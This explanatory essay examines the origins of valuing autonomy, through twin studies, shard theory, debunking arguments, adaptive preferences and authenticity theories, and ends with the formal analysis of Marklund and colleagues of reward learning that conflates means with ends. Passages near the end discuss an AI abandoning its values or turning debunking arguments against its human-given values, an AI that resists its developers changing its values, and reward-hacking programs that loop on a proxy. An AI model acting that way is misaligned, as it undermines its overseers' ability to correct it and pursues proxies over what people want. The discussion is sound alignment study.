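Humans didn't necessarily inherit a wish for autonomy from their foraging ancestors. Bullying is risky where everyone can leave and has a weapon, and each generation could learn from experience to resent it. Not all foragers are egalitarian, either. Societies on the Pacific coast of North America that lived on salmon had hereditary nobles and slaves. Foragers show that people can value autonomy highly without modern schools, markets or liberal philosophers, but it is unclear how much this depends on living in small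 groups that can easily split up.

### Genes and differences between people

Twin studies seem to offer a more direct test. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values that people in many countries recognise, one of which is self-direction, meaning independence in thought and action. His questionnaires describe people who like to make their own decisions and ask respondents how similar they are. (Some personality tests have a scale called "self-directedness", but this measures how responsible and purposeful people are, not how much they value autonomy.)

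Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' answers are more alike, and both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, the difference is probably genetic. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

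If the correlations were 0.40 and 0.22, for example, heritability would be 0.36. Studies that gave Schwartz's questionnaires to twins, such as one in Australia by Julie Schermer and colleagues (2008), generally find that genes account for a modest to moderate share of the differences in people's values. Most of the rest comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error. Growing up in the same home seems to make twins' values only slightly more alike.

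Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so a heritability of 36% does not mean that a value is 36% innate. Suppose everyone's score for valuing autonomy in country A includes the same 50 points. Genes add 3 points for half the people and subtract 3 for the other half, which gives a variance of 3² = 9. Upbringing adds or subtracts 4 points, independently of genes, which gives a variance of 4² = 16. Heritability is then 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 36%.

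| Country | Source of the shared 50 points | Variance from genes | Variance from upbringing | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inborn | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| B | Lessons in every school | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| C | Inborn | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| D | Lessons in every school | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Heritability measures only differences between people, so the 50 points everyone shares don't affect it. That is why heritability is zero in country C, where people are born valuing autonomy, and 90% in country D, where they learn most of it at school. The number of fingers people have is a real example similar to country C. Genes explain why people have ten, but accidents cause most of the differences, so heritability is low.

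The example also shows that heritability within countries can't explain a gap between them. If the schools in country B began teaching only 30 points' worth of autonomy, the average would fall by 20 points for purely cultural reasons, and heritability would still be 36%. Twin studies therefore provide no evidence about whether the differences that Freundt and Herz found are genetic.

Twin studies are evidence against the idea that people in the same society differ in how much they value autonomy mainly because their parents raised them differently. If parents' lessons generally had that effect, siblings who heard the same lessons should grow up more alike than they do. The hospital patient whose mother taught her to distrust doctors may still be right about where her own wish came from.

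### Simple rewards or a richer inheritance

People could be born with very little built into their brains and still come to value autonomy nearly everywhere. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner developed in 2022 to help make AI systems safer, explains how. They assume that people are born with fairly crude reward circuits, while most of the brain starts out largely random and learns from experience. When a baby drinks juice and likes it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. In time the baby develops a "shard", a part of its decision-making that becomes active near juice and steers the baby towards it. On this theory, adult values are large collections of shards, each active in particular situations.

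The theory can easily be extended to autonomy, though it wasn't designed to explain it. A toddler is more likely to get a snack she likes when she picks it herself than when her brother picks it. She is also rewarded for wriggling free when someone holds her down. After thousands of such episodes, she wants to decide for herself even when someone else would decide equally well. Nearly every child has these experiences, so nearly every child would acquire this desire, and it could look innate even without a gene for autonomy.

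Pope and Turner also argue that genes couldn't simply specify a value like autonomy. Their example is the fear of death. Each brain learns its own concept of death and stores it in a place the genome can't predict, so the genome can't attach fear to it directly. The concept of governing one's own life seems at least as hard for the genome to locate.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this misunderstands evolution. Some genetic variants build a slightly different body or brain, and those that work better spread, so the finished trait never has to be specified in advance. If it did, he argued, nobody would have a spine or a retina. This is a fair reply to the claim that complex traits can't evolve, but a spine doesn't have to be connected to a concept that a person learns at the age of six. Miller still needs a plausible way for genes to make people care about something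 that abstract.

His main evidence comes from behaviour genetics. A review of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49% and, for most traits, very little effect of the shared home. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious and moral values are heritable too. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of behaviour tends to rise as people grow up. He thinks this is hard to reconcile with a theory that genes have most of their effect before birth and experience accounts for the rest.

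Shard theory is consistent with much of this. If some babies are born with slightly stronger rewards for getting their way, they will practise getting it more, choose friends and later jobs that let them get it, and value autonomy more at forty than at four. So small inborn differences in reward could produce heritable differences in values, and the heritability would rise with age. Views about tax are also heritable, though nobody supposes that people are born with them. Miller's evidence is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that inborn differences hardly matter, but it doesn't show that genes specify the values themselves.

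Byrnes suggests a rule of thumb for telling innate drives from learned behaviour. He takes differences in how much people within the same culture want something as a sign of an innate drive, because everyone would adopt a habit that was simply a good idea. Differences between whole cultures suggest to him that the behaviour is learned. He stated the rule while defending the idea of an innate drive for social status, which he thinks exists everywhere but is stronger in some people than in others, as hunger is. A critic had argued that all children depend on other people's goodwill, and so could all learn early that status matters. The critic accepted Byrnes's distinction between variation within and across cultures, but still doubted that the drive is specific to status.

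The rule suggests that the value people place on autonomy is partly innate and partly learned. Some people pay to choose and others pay to avoid choosing, which would point to an innate drive of varying strength. The differences between countries would point to learning. But Byrnes expects exceptions to the rule, and autonomy could easily be one. People in the same country have very different lives, so a nurse who has seen patients suffer from bad choices may feel differently about choosing than a tenant who has lived under a meddling landlord, whatever their genes. And if people value choice more when they have less of it, two countries could differ even if their citizens had been taught the same values.

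The most plausible reading of this evidence is that people inherit a simple liking for control and dislike of restraint, which experience and culture turn into a wish to make particular decisions themselves. Studies of adopted children could help test this. If children born in one country and raised from infancy in another want to make their own decisions about as much as other people raised there do, the gap between those countries is not genetic. If the adoptees who want this most tend to have biological parents who also want it strongly, despite never having met them, inborn differences matter too.

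## Whether a value's origin counts against it

Suppose the hospital patient's doctor tells her that she wants to choose only because her mother taught her to distrust doctors. The doctor may be right about where the wish came from, but it isn't obvious why that should count against it. The doctor could mean that the patient has no good reason to think choosing matters, or that the wish isn't really hers.

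### When an origin is a reason for doubt

If the doctor means that she has no good reason, the remark is a debunking argument. Such arguments, as Srinivasan explains in *Genealogy of Belief* (2015), go from a claim about what caused a belief to a negative conclusion about how well supported it is. The doctor's version would be:

1. The patient's upbringing caused her to believe that having a say is worth wanting as an end.
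2. It would have caused this belief whether or not having a say was worth wanting.
3. Nobody has good grounds for a belief if its cause had nothing to do with whether it is true.
4. So she has no good grounds for her belief.

The argument is about a belief because a desire can't be true or false. If she wants a say but makes no claim about its worth, the argument doesn't apply to her.

The usual reply is that the doctor has committed the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that can cause self-loathing. Some people trace his views on alienation to the disease. Even if they are right, anyone who rejects those views still has to find fault with his arguments.

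But an origin can undermine a belief. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Premise 3 therefore seems sound, and the question is how much the patient's upbringing resembles the pill.

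For the argument to work, premise 1 must mean that the patient's upbringing explains her belief without good reasons playing any role. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but as Kahane points out, that is no objection to relativity. Similarly, the mother's lessons may only have made the patient pay attention to how doctors treat people, and what she saw may then have convinced her.

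Whether premise 2 is true depends on exactly what she believes. If doctors had listened to her mother, her mother would probably have taught her something else. The lesson therefore depended on evidence that having a say protects patients, so it is a reasonable source for the belief that choosing is useful as a means. But her mother's experience was not evidence that choosing is worth wanting even when the doctor would choose equally well.

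Debunking arguments threaten ends more than means. Someone who doubts a means can check whether it works. With an end, as Kahane notes, people soon run out of reasons and fall back on intuition, and if that intuition has a disreputable source, they may have nothing else to support the end. Even then, the argument doesn't show that the belief is false. It can also apply to both sides of a disagreement, since a doctor may have learned in medical school to believe that only medical results matter.

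### Street's dilemma

Many philosophers are realists about value, meaning they think some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, even those held after reflection. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists can't satisfactorily explain how evolution relates to the truth about value.

Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures inclined to seek danger or harm their own young would have left fewer descendants, which helps explain why people nearly everywhere value survival, put their own children first and return favours. She thinks the influence was indirect. Selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and humans later formed considered judgements that usually agree with such tendencies but sometimes reject them. If humans had evolved more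 like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, people would probably judge infanticide differently.

A realist has to say whether the evolutionary history of human values has any connection with the truth about value. If it has none, people would need incredible luck to end up with mostly correct values. A realist might hope that careful reflection could correct the errors. Street replies that people can only assess one value by appealing to others, which have all been exposed to the same evolutionary influence.

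The realist might instead say that evolution shaped our values to match what is really good, because ancestors who could recognise it survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one explains our values better. People who felt they ought to return favours did better because returning favours brought them more help, much as pulling a hand away from a hot surface prevents burns. This explanation works whether or not there is a truth, independent of what people think, about whether we ought to return favours.

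Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on what creatures value. She illustrates this with a view on which something is valuable for a person if that person's judgement that it is valuable would survive testing against their other judgements. The person can still be wrong about particular things, but they don't have to worry that their values as a whole fail to match some independent standard.

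Realists have several replies. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes hold ethical beliefs because they recognise good reasons, a purely causal account of those beliefs will be incomplete, as it would be for the beliefs of competent mathematicians. This reply is most promising for principles that people reach by reasoning. It helps less with a basic liking for control, which babies show before they can reason about what is good. Other critics point out that the principle behind debunking arguments is itself an abstract philosophical belief. It is hard to see how its truth could have caused anyone to believe it, and if it didn't, the principle fails its own test. Kahane adds that values differ so much between and within cultures that evolution can't straightforwardly explain them all. Street therefore needs to show that whatever else shaped people's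 values did not bring those values closer to the truth.

### Innate values get no exemption

An innate value isn't guaranteed to be sound, because natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce. Yet people sometimes assume that learned values are more suspect than innate ones. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people should have more confidence in beliefs they form naturally, before anyone can teach them. As Kahane says, this was reasonable for someone who believed that God had designed human nature.

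Street writes that a dilemma like hers arises for any cause of people's values, not just evolution, if its influence is large enough and scientists can explain that influence without mentioning independent truths about value. Both culture and evolution could meet these conditions. If the doctor can dismiss the patient's wish for a say because she learned it from her mother, a sceptic can dismiss her wish to avoid pain because it evolved.

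Kahane shows how hard it is to debunk only the values one dislikes. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. But Nietzsche would have blamed the same religion for Singer's own concern for everyone's welfare. Singer also thinks that evolution explains why people favour their relatives, while impartial concern for everyone comes from reason. Kahane compares this to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his backyard that his backyard is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world, when counting more grass won't help if counting grass is pointless.

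Debunking arguments also assume that there is an independent truth about value that people could miss. If value instead depends on people's own deepest concerns, as Street believes, having a cause doesn't discredit those concerns. Dale and Saad point out that learning about the cause could still matter if it would lead someone to give up a value on reflection. If value is independent of people's concerns, both innate and acquired ends need more support than their origins can provide. On either view, acquired values are no more suspect than innate ones just because they were taught.

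One reason to be more suspicious of installed values than evolved ones is that teachers, advertisers and rulers, unlike evolution, have interests and may promote a value because it benefits them. A tenant whose landlord taught him that obedience is a virtue has a specific reason to reconsider it. Williams's test, which requires power to be the sole reason for someone's acceptance, applies to this kind of case. By contrast, the patient's mother gained only her daughter's greater safety from the lessons she taught.

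### Debunking arguments and AI

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values. If such an argument discredited all human values beyond repair, engineers would have nothing to aim for. Telling an AI to follow "the true moral theory" would not solve this, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. Narrower ones might change some of what engineers aim for. For example, if people discount the interests of animals or digital minds only because of old tribal instincts, engineers might have reason not to give that bias to an AI.

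Even if the arguments are unsound, an AI that first encounters them after training might abandon values that its developers thought were secure. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since a capable AI could find them online, or notice the gap and conclude that someone had something to hide. But they think it would also be dangerous to train an AI to accept every debunking argument. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species might go on to reject special concern for friends and family. It could also use the argument against its own values, which came from humans, who often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth.

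They conclude that developers should prefer AIs that change their values too little, rather than too much, in response to debunking arguments, as long as humans can correct the mistakes. They argue that responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well wouldn't make an otherwise dangerous AI safe. But a cautious AI will also keep any serious moral errors it started with, so this approach relies heavily on humans noticing those errors and still being able to correct them.

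Dale and Saad also propose giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in moral duties and rules) and a defender of common-sense morality. All three read made-up evidence that evolution explains the belief that premature death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to save the person. The proposal is only a sketch, and three copies of one model might well accept the same bad argument. It also suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, excludes driving on a motorway.

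### Wants that fit poor options

The patient could tell her doctor that she has no theory about what is objectively good, and that she simply cares about having a say. The doctor might reply that she doesn't really care about it, and is only repeating what her mother cared about. The doctor would then be doubting that the value is her own. Philosophers have raised this doubt most famously about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options.

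In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought the problem was how the preference forms. Without noticing, the fox lowers its opinion of the grapes because this spares it frustration. A violinist who loses the use of a hand and learns to love teaching also adjusts her preferences to what is possible, but she does so deliberately. Elster also observed that adapted preferences tend to reverse when the lost option becomes available again, while preferences formed by experiencing both options usually don't.

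Amartya Sen was more concerned with how adaptation can hide deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were almost certainly no healthier than the widowers. They seem to have learned to expect little, so a government that relied on their answers would have done nothing for them.

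Martha Nussbaum argued that the way a preference forms can't be the whole problem, because people also adapt sensibly, as when they give up a childhood dream of flying like a bird. She judges preferences partly by their content, using a list of things that everyone should be able to do, including living in good health and planning one's own life. This makes it easier to say what is wrong with a woman's acceptance of violence from her husband. But the list itself needs a defense, and a critic may suspect that it includes planning one's own life because of Nussbaum's own culture.

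Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that people in such situations can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may want to be healthy as much as anyone, but also need the goodwill of the family she depends on. She goes without food to keep her place in the household, and may stop once she has an income of her own. Khader still counts preferences as adaptive if they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. But she thinks outsiders should identify such preferences by talking with the people concerned.

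### Present endorsement and past history

An account of ownership should also cover people whose options were good. According to Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. In his early work, endorsing a desire meant wanting to be moved by it. An addict who wishes his craving had no power over him doesn't own it in this sense, while an addict who is happy with his craving does. Frankfurt later defined endorsement as a kind of satisfaction with one's desires rather than a further desire. In both versions, it makes no difference how the desire arose.

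But a manipulator could install the endorsement as well. Christman tries to rule this out by testing whether the person would have resisted the desire's development. Mele later gave the example of two professors in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is devoted to her work because of choices she has made over many years. Beth is less driven until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth then endorses her devotion to work exactly as Ann does, but it seems less her own. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life and left her with values she can't practically get rid of.

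Frankfurt and Mele draw nearly opposite conclusions from a value that someone can't shed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt thinks that being unable to will anything else is the best indication of where a person stands. A mother who can't bring herself to abandon her child is an example. Mele could agree about the mother, because he objects to an unshakeable value only when it got there by bypassing her, but he and Frankfurt would still disagree about Beth.

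Theories that require a person's values to have a suitable history face a problem with children. No child chooses her first values, and if that disqualified them, nobody would have any values of her own to start from. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that upbringing makes autonomy possible. To govern her life, a person needs lasting values that affect her self-esteem and determine which desires she acts on. Copp thinks that without a society to supply concepts, examples and stable expectations, people would mostly be driven by their needs.

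Copp imagines a Mr Lonely, who joins a religious cult for company and ends up sharing its values. If members threatened to reject him unless he conformed, they compromised his autonomy. Even without threats, he was less than fully autonomous if he could have noticed and resisted the change but didn't. If he saw what was happening and accepted it because he valued friendship, he lost no autonomy. A child differs from Mr Lonely because before her upbringing there is no autonomous person whose control anyone could override. Copp compares her to a robot whose builders install its values before they switch it on. The robot could still be autonomous if it went on to govern its life by those values.

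This seems right about ordinary childhoods, but parents could also raise a daughter who is unable to question anything they taught her. Copp can say that she isn't autonomous, since he thinks autonomous people must be able to reconsider their values. The problem is that her upbringing took away this ability, and the fact that she didn't choose her upbringing can't explain that loss.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt considered a desire irrational if it would disappear after the person repeatedly and vividly imagined all the relevant facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose a student avoids a business career only because his parents sneered at businesspeople. His aversion might fade if he thought hard enough about what businesspeople do. Brandt meant to test whether a desire is rational, not whether it is the person's own, but his test suggests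 a way to distinguish values that rest on mistakes from others. One weakness is that some desires from early childhood may be too firmly fixed for any information to remove, and Brandt accepted that these would pass. Vivid information can also destroy harmless desires, such as when thinking about digestion at dinner spoils someone's appetite.

### Four cases

Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes a deferential wife who wears the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves wherever his job takes him. She has few interests of her own and considers them less important than his. She is proud to serve him because she thinks that is a wife's proper role. A nun who has freely vowed obedience also does what others tell her, but she considered other lives and chose this one for her faith.

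The remaining two cases are about the love of independence. One woman was happy in a close community until a psychologist secretly conditioned her to love running her own life. The other has loved it since childhood because her parents encouraged it. The table applies each theory to all four people. The last row covers a type of theory that Reath describes in *Autonomy, ethical* (1998). Under this type of theory, people lack autonomy if their values fail certain objective standards, for example by being clearly bad for them.

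| Theory | Nun who freely vows obedience | Deferential wife | Woman secretly conditioned to love independence | Woman raised to love independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she endorses it now | Her own | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Christman: she would not have resisted its development | Her own | Depends on whether she would have resisted, and can reflect freely | Not her own, if she would have resisted | Her own, unless she would have resisted |
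| Mele: nobody bypassed her control and left her stuck with it | Her own | Depends on her upbringing | Not her own, if she can't shed it | Her own, if she could question it as she grew up |
| Copp: she governs her life by values she can reconsider | Her own | Her own, if she can reconsider | Compromised by manipulation | Her own |
| Brandt: it would survive full information | Depends partly on whether her faith would | Doubtful | Rational if it would survive | Rational if it would survive |
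| Objective standards | Disputed | Probably not autonomous | Passes | Passes |

The case of the secretly conditioned woman is the most useful of the four for testing the theories. She now loves the same thing as the woman raised to love it, and both learned to love it from someone else. It seems plausible that only the woman who was raised that way has a value of her own. If so, neither the content of the value nor the fact that it came from someone else can explain the difference. The best explanation is that the psychologist overrode the judgement of a woman who already had values and could have refused. That counts against Frankfurt's view, and against judging values only by objective standards. But if she learns what happened, thinks it over for twenty years and decides to keep her independent life, it is hard to insist that the value still belongs to the psychologist.

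The theories divide differently over the deferential wife. Hill himself objected that she doesn't appreciate her rights as an equal, and his objection applies wherever her wishes came from. Someone could agree with him and still accept that the wishes are her own, since people's own values can be bad for them. Her friends might then have reason to argue with her but not to make decisions for her, since she would only be deferring to them instead.

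### Choosing to obey

The nun thought carefully about her life and decided to let others run much of it. Her vow reduces her autonomy in the sense of having the choice, but she made it as part of governing her own life, so people who respect her autonomy in that broader sense have reason to respect the vow. The mother who leaves a hospital decision to her doctor and the people in the lottery experiment who would pay not to choose are smaller examples.

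Mill thought there was a limit. In *On Liberty*, he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. The nun hasn't gone that far as long as she can leave. Gerald Dworkin came to think that autonomy requires some ability to change one's preferences and act on the new ones, which the nun keeps even if she never uses it.

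The harder case is a nun who asks her convent to keep her there if she ever changes her mind. Her present wish and her later one might both be carefully thought out and fully her own, so we can't decide which to respect by asking which is hers. Mill's argument favours the later wish, because keeping her there once she wants to leave would use her past choice to prevent her from making any more.

### Lewis's conditioners

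In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about a future generation of "conditioners" who have mastered human psychology, no longer believe in objective morality, and can choose the values of everyone after them. Earlier teachers, he thought, passed on values that bound them too, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. The conditioners would instead shape people as a poultry-keeper shapes chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about. He thought that without a belief in objective value, rulers could only be tyrants and those who obeyed them slaves.

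The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this seriously, partly because advanced AI could give a few people that kind of power over the future. But he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Under it, if there is no objective morality, every parent who teaches a child to share would count as a tyrant. Carlsmith points out that small children don't yet have settled values for their parents to respect, so parents can't avoid helping to create those values.

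He separates creating a person from altering one. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and be glad to exist. Creating Bob doesn't override anyone's values, but breaking into Alice's house at night and changing her brain so that she loves joy would override hers. Bob isn't a slave just because someone foresaw and intended his choices, since he still makes them with his own reasoning and motives, and everyone's motives have causes. This agrees with Copp's view of the robot.

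Current AI training methods are harder to classify. Developers adjust a system's internals many times, and during training it may acquire values that it doesn't want them to change. Carlsmith thinks that if such a system mattered morally, further training could raise the same ethical problem as changing Alice's brain.

Carlsmith doesn't offer a complete theory of when it is acceptable to change the values of people who already exist, but he thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into and can walk away. The method matters too, and he is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by rewiring his brain. He would allow forcible rewiring in extreme cases, such as when it is the only way to stop a Nazi who is about to kill five children. The reason would be to prevent the murders, not that the Nazi has different values.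 Carlsmith adds that objective morality wouldn't remove the need for such limits, because knowing the true values wouldn't entitle anyone to brainwash other people into holding them. This is a good answer to Lewis, who made the difference between teaching and conditioning depend on what the teacher believes about morality.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann, who studies the effects of AI on human values, has proposed a more definite criterion. She judges a change in values by how it happened rather than by whether the new value is better, because the change also alters the standards a person would use to compare the old value with the new one. Three of her examples end with someone loving jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its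 members love jazz. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them.

Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any time. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed its system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann therefore judges a change by how far people determine it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

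She also thinks it can be wrong to block a legitimate change. A school that measures everything by grades may teach students to stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, so they never discover that they could care about either. An AI assistant that suggests hobbies to fit someone's existing tastes could have a similar effect.

The criterion gives plausible answers for the secretly conditioned woman and the nun. It is less helpful for children, who can't direct their own upbringing, and Ammann says it still needs testing on parenting and education. Some good changes also can't be stopped halfway. A patient can decide for herself whether to have an operation that will permanently change her personality, but she can't alter its course once it has begun.

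A more basic objection is that the criterion presupposes the value in dispute. Self-determination is a form of autonomy. If people value it only because of how they grew up, using it to decide which changes are legitimate favours one culture's values over another's. A young man whose community expects its elders to form his character may see nothing wrong with a change he neither started nor controlled. Ammann argues that people would endorse self-determination if they followed Kant's rule of acting as they would want everyone to act, or designed a society without knowing their place in it, as John Rawls proposed. But the objector can say that these methods already treat each person's judgement as authoritative.

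Ammann also borrows an argument from Mill that avoids this problem. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. Self-determination is then a means of finding and correcting mistakes, so someone can accept the argument without wanting autonomy as an end. The elders could accept it if they thought their tradition might contain errors. If they are certain it doesn't, the argument gives them no reason to let the young man decide.

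## Why a system that learns from choices mistakes means for ends

Engineers who build an AI assistant seldom know where its users' values came from. They mostly have to rely on what people choose, and common methods of learning from choices can confuse what someone wants as an end with what she thinks will lead to it.

### One choice, two explanations

In the example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and there are two possible explanations for her choice. The table gives made-up scores for how much she enjoys each food now and how much she expects to gain or lose from it later.

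| | Enjoyment now | Expected later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice likes vegetables: vegetables | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alice likes vegetables: ice cream | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice wants to be healthy: vegetables | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alice wants to be healthy: ice cream | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Vegetables lead by two points in both cases. Researchers usually assume that people sometimes pick the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close. If *d* is the lead in points, a standard formula is:

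chance of choosing vegetables = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

A lead of two points gives Alice an 88% chance of choosing vegetables. Over a thousand such meals, she would choose them about 880 times under either explanation, so watching more meals of the same kind would not show which is true. The explanations predict different choices only when something changes. If a shop starts selling ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, it will score 3 + 4 = 7 for the Alice who wants to be healthy and still 1 for the other.

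*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a similar example from chess. A player often prefers a line of play that captures the opponent's queen, but only because she thinks it will help her win. A program that learned to treat capturing the queen as a goal in itself might take it and lose the game.

### A mixture of reward and value

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. Let *r* be the person's true reward function, which covers her ends, and *V* her value function, which also counts what she expects to follow. A learned reward function *r̂* conflates the two if:

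*c* *r̂* + *k* = (1 − *β*) *r* + *β* *V*

Here *β* is the value function's share of the mixture. It is greater than 0 and at most 1. When it is 1, the learned reward is the value function. To allow for differences of scale, *c* can be any positive number and *k* can be any number. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is hottest.

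Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show that even a small *β* can be disastrous, although means usually lead to ends. At each step, a program earns 0 in a waiting state, −1 in a state that is only a means, and a large reward *M* in the end state. In the first two states, it can either stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability *ε*. A move from the means always leads to the end, and from the end the program always returns to waiting.

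If *M* is 20 and *ε* is 1%, a program that always tries to move on will wait 100 steps on average, then spend one step at the means and one at the end. The cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the highest rate any behaviour can achieve.

The next table compares the true reward with a learned reward in which *β* is 0.1. Because the program runs forever, *V* measures how much more than the long-run average the program can expect to earn from each starting state. Only the differences in *V* between states matter, so the table sets *V* to 0 in the waiting state.

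| State | True reward *r* | Value *V* | Learned reward *r̂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | about 1 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 | about 20 |

The means has a high value because the end is one step away. A tenth of that value is enough to raise the means' reward from −1 to roughly +1. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns about 21 points in 102 steps, or 0.21 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. A program that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the means forever, losing a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result in this world.

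The program goes wrong when *β* passes about 0.06. The formulas of Marklund and colleagues imply a threshold of roughly *ε* + 1/*M*, here 0.01 + 0.05, which falls towards zero as the end becomes more valuable and harder to reach. This is the idea behind their first theorem, which states that however small the degree of conflation, the program will do as badly as possible if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

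Mill's miser resembles this program, since he pursues money and never uses it to buy anything. But money has become one of the miser's own ends, whereas the program's owner still wants only what she wanted before.

### Rewarding progress safely

Engineers knew about a related problem long before they built systems that learn rewards from human choices. A program that gets no reward until it reaches its goal may take a very long time to get there, so engineers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

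*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the problem by Klassen (2016), uses a simpler version. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step, gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

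Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays a bonus for the change in potential whenever the program moves to a new state *s*′:

bonus = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, unless it is 1. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses never change which behaviour is best, and that any other kind may change it unless the engineer knows more about the environment. A course at Brown University (2024) teaches this, for *γ* = 1, as the rule that the bonuses around any loop must add up to zero. In Klassen's example, the bicycle would gain 3 for a step forward and lose 3 for a step back, so going back and forth would again leave it 2 points down.

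The rule shows what goes wrong in the three-state world. Suppose an engineer keeps the true reward and uses *V* as the potential. The program gets a bonus of 18.6 for moving from waiting to the means, another 1.2 for moving on to the end, and a penalty of 19.8 for going back to waiting. These add up to zero, and the program gets no bonus for staying at the means. The value function is therefore a good guide when used to reward the program for getting closer to the end, but using it to reward the program for being close is dangerous.

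### How training produces the mistake

In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and say which they prefer. An algorithm then looks for the reward function that best explains their answers. The method assumes that people judge each clip by the reward earned within it, but people also look ahead. If a robot is searching for treasure, a viewer will probably prefer a clip of it heading towards the treasure to one of it entering a dead end, even if it finds nothing in either.

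Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people add the reward in the clip to the value of the state where it ends. Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in state *A* and the other in state *B*. The starting state contributes the same reward to both, so the viewer's preference depends on *V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*). The algorithm attributes that preference to *r̂*(*A*) − *r̂*(*B*). If enough such comparisons link all the states, the two differences must match for every pair of states. The learned reward is then the value function plus a constant (their second theorem), so *β* is 1. In Alice's case, the algorithm would give vegetables two points more than ice cream even if she dislikes the taste.

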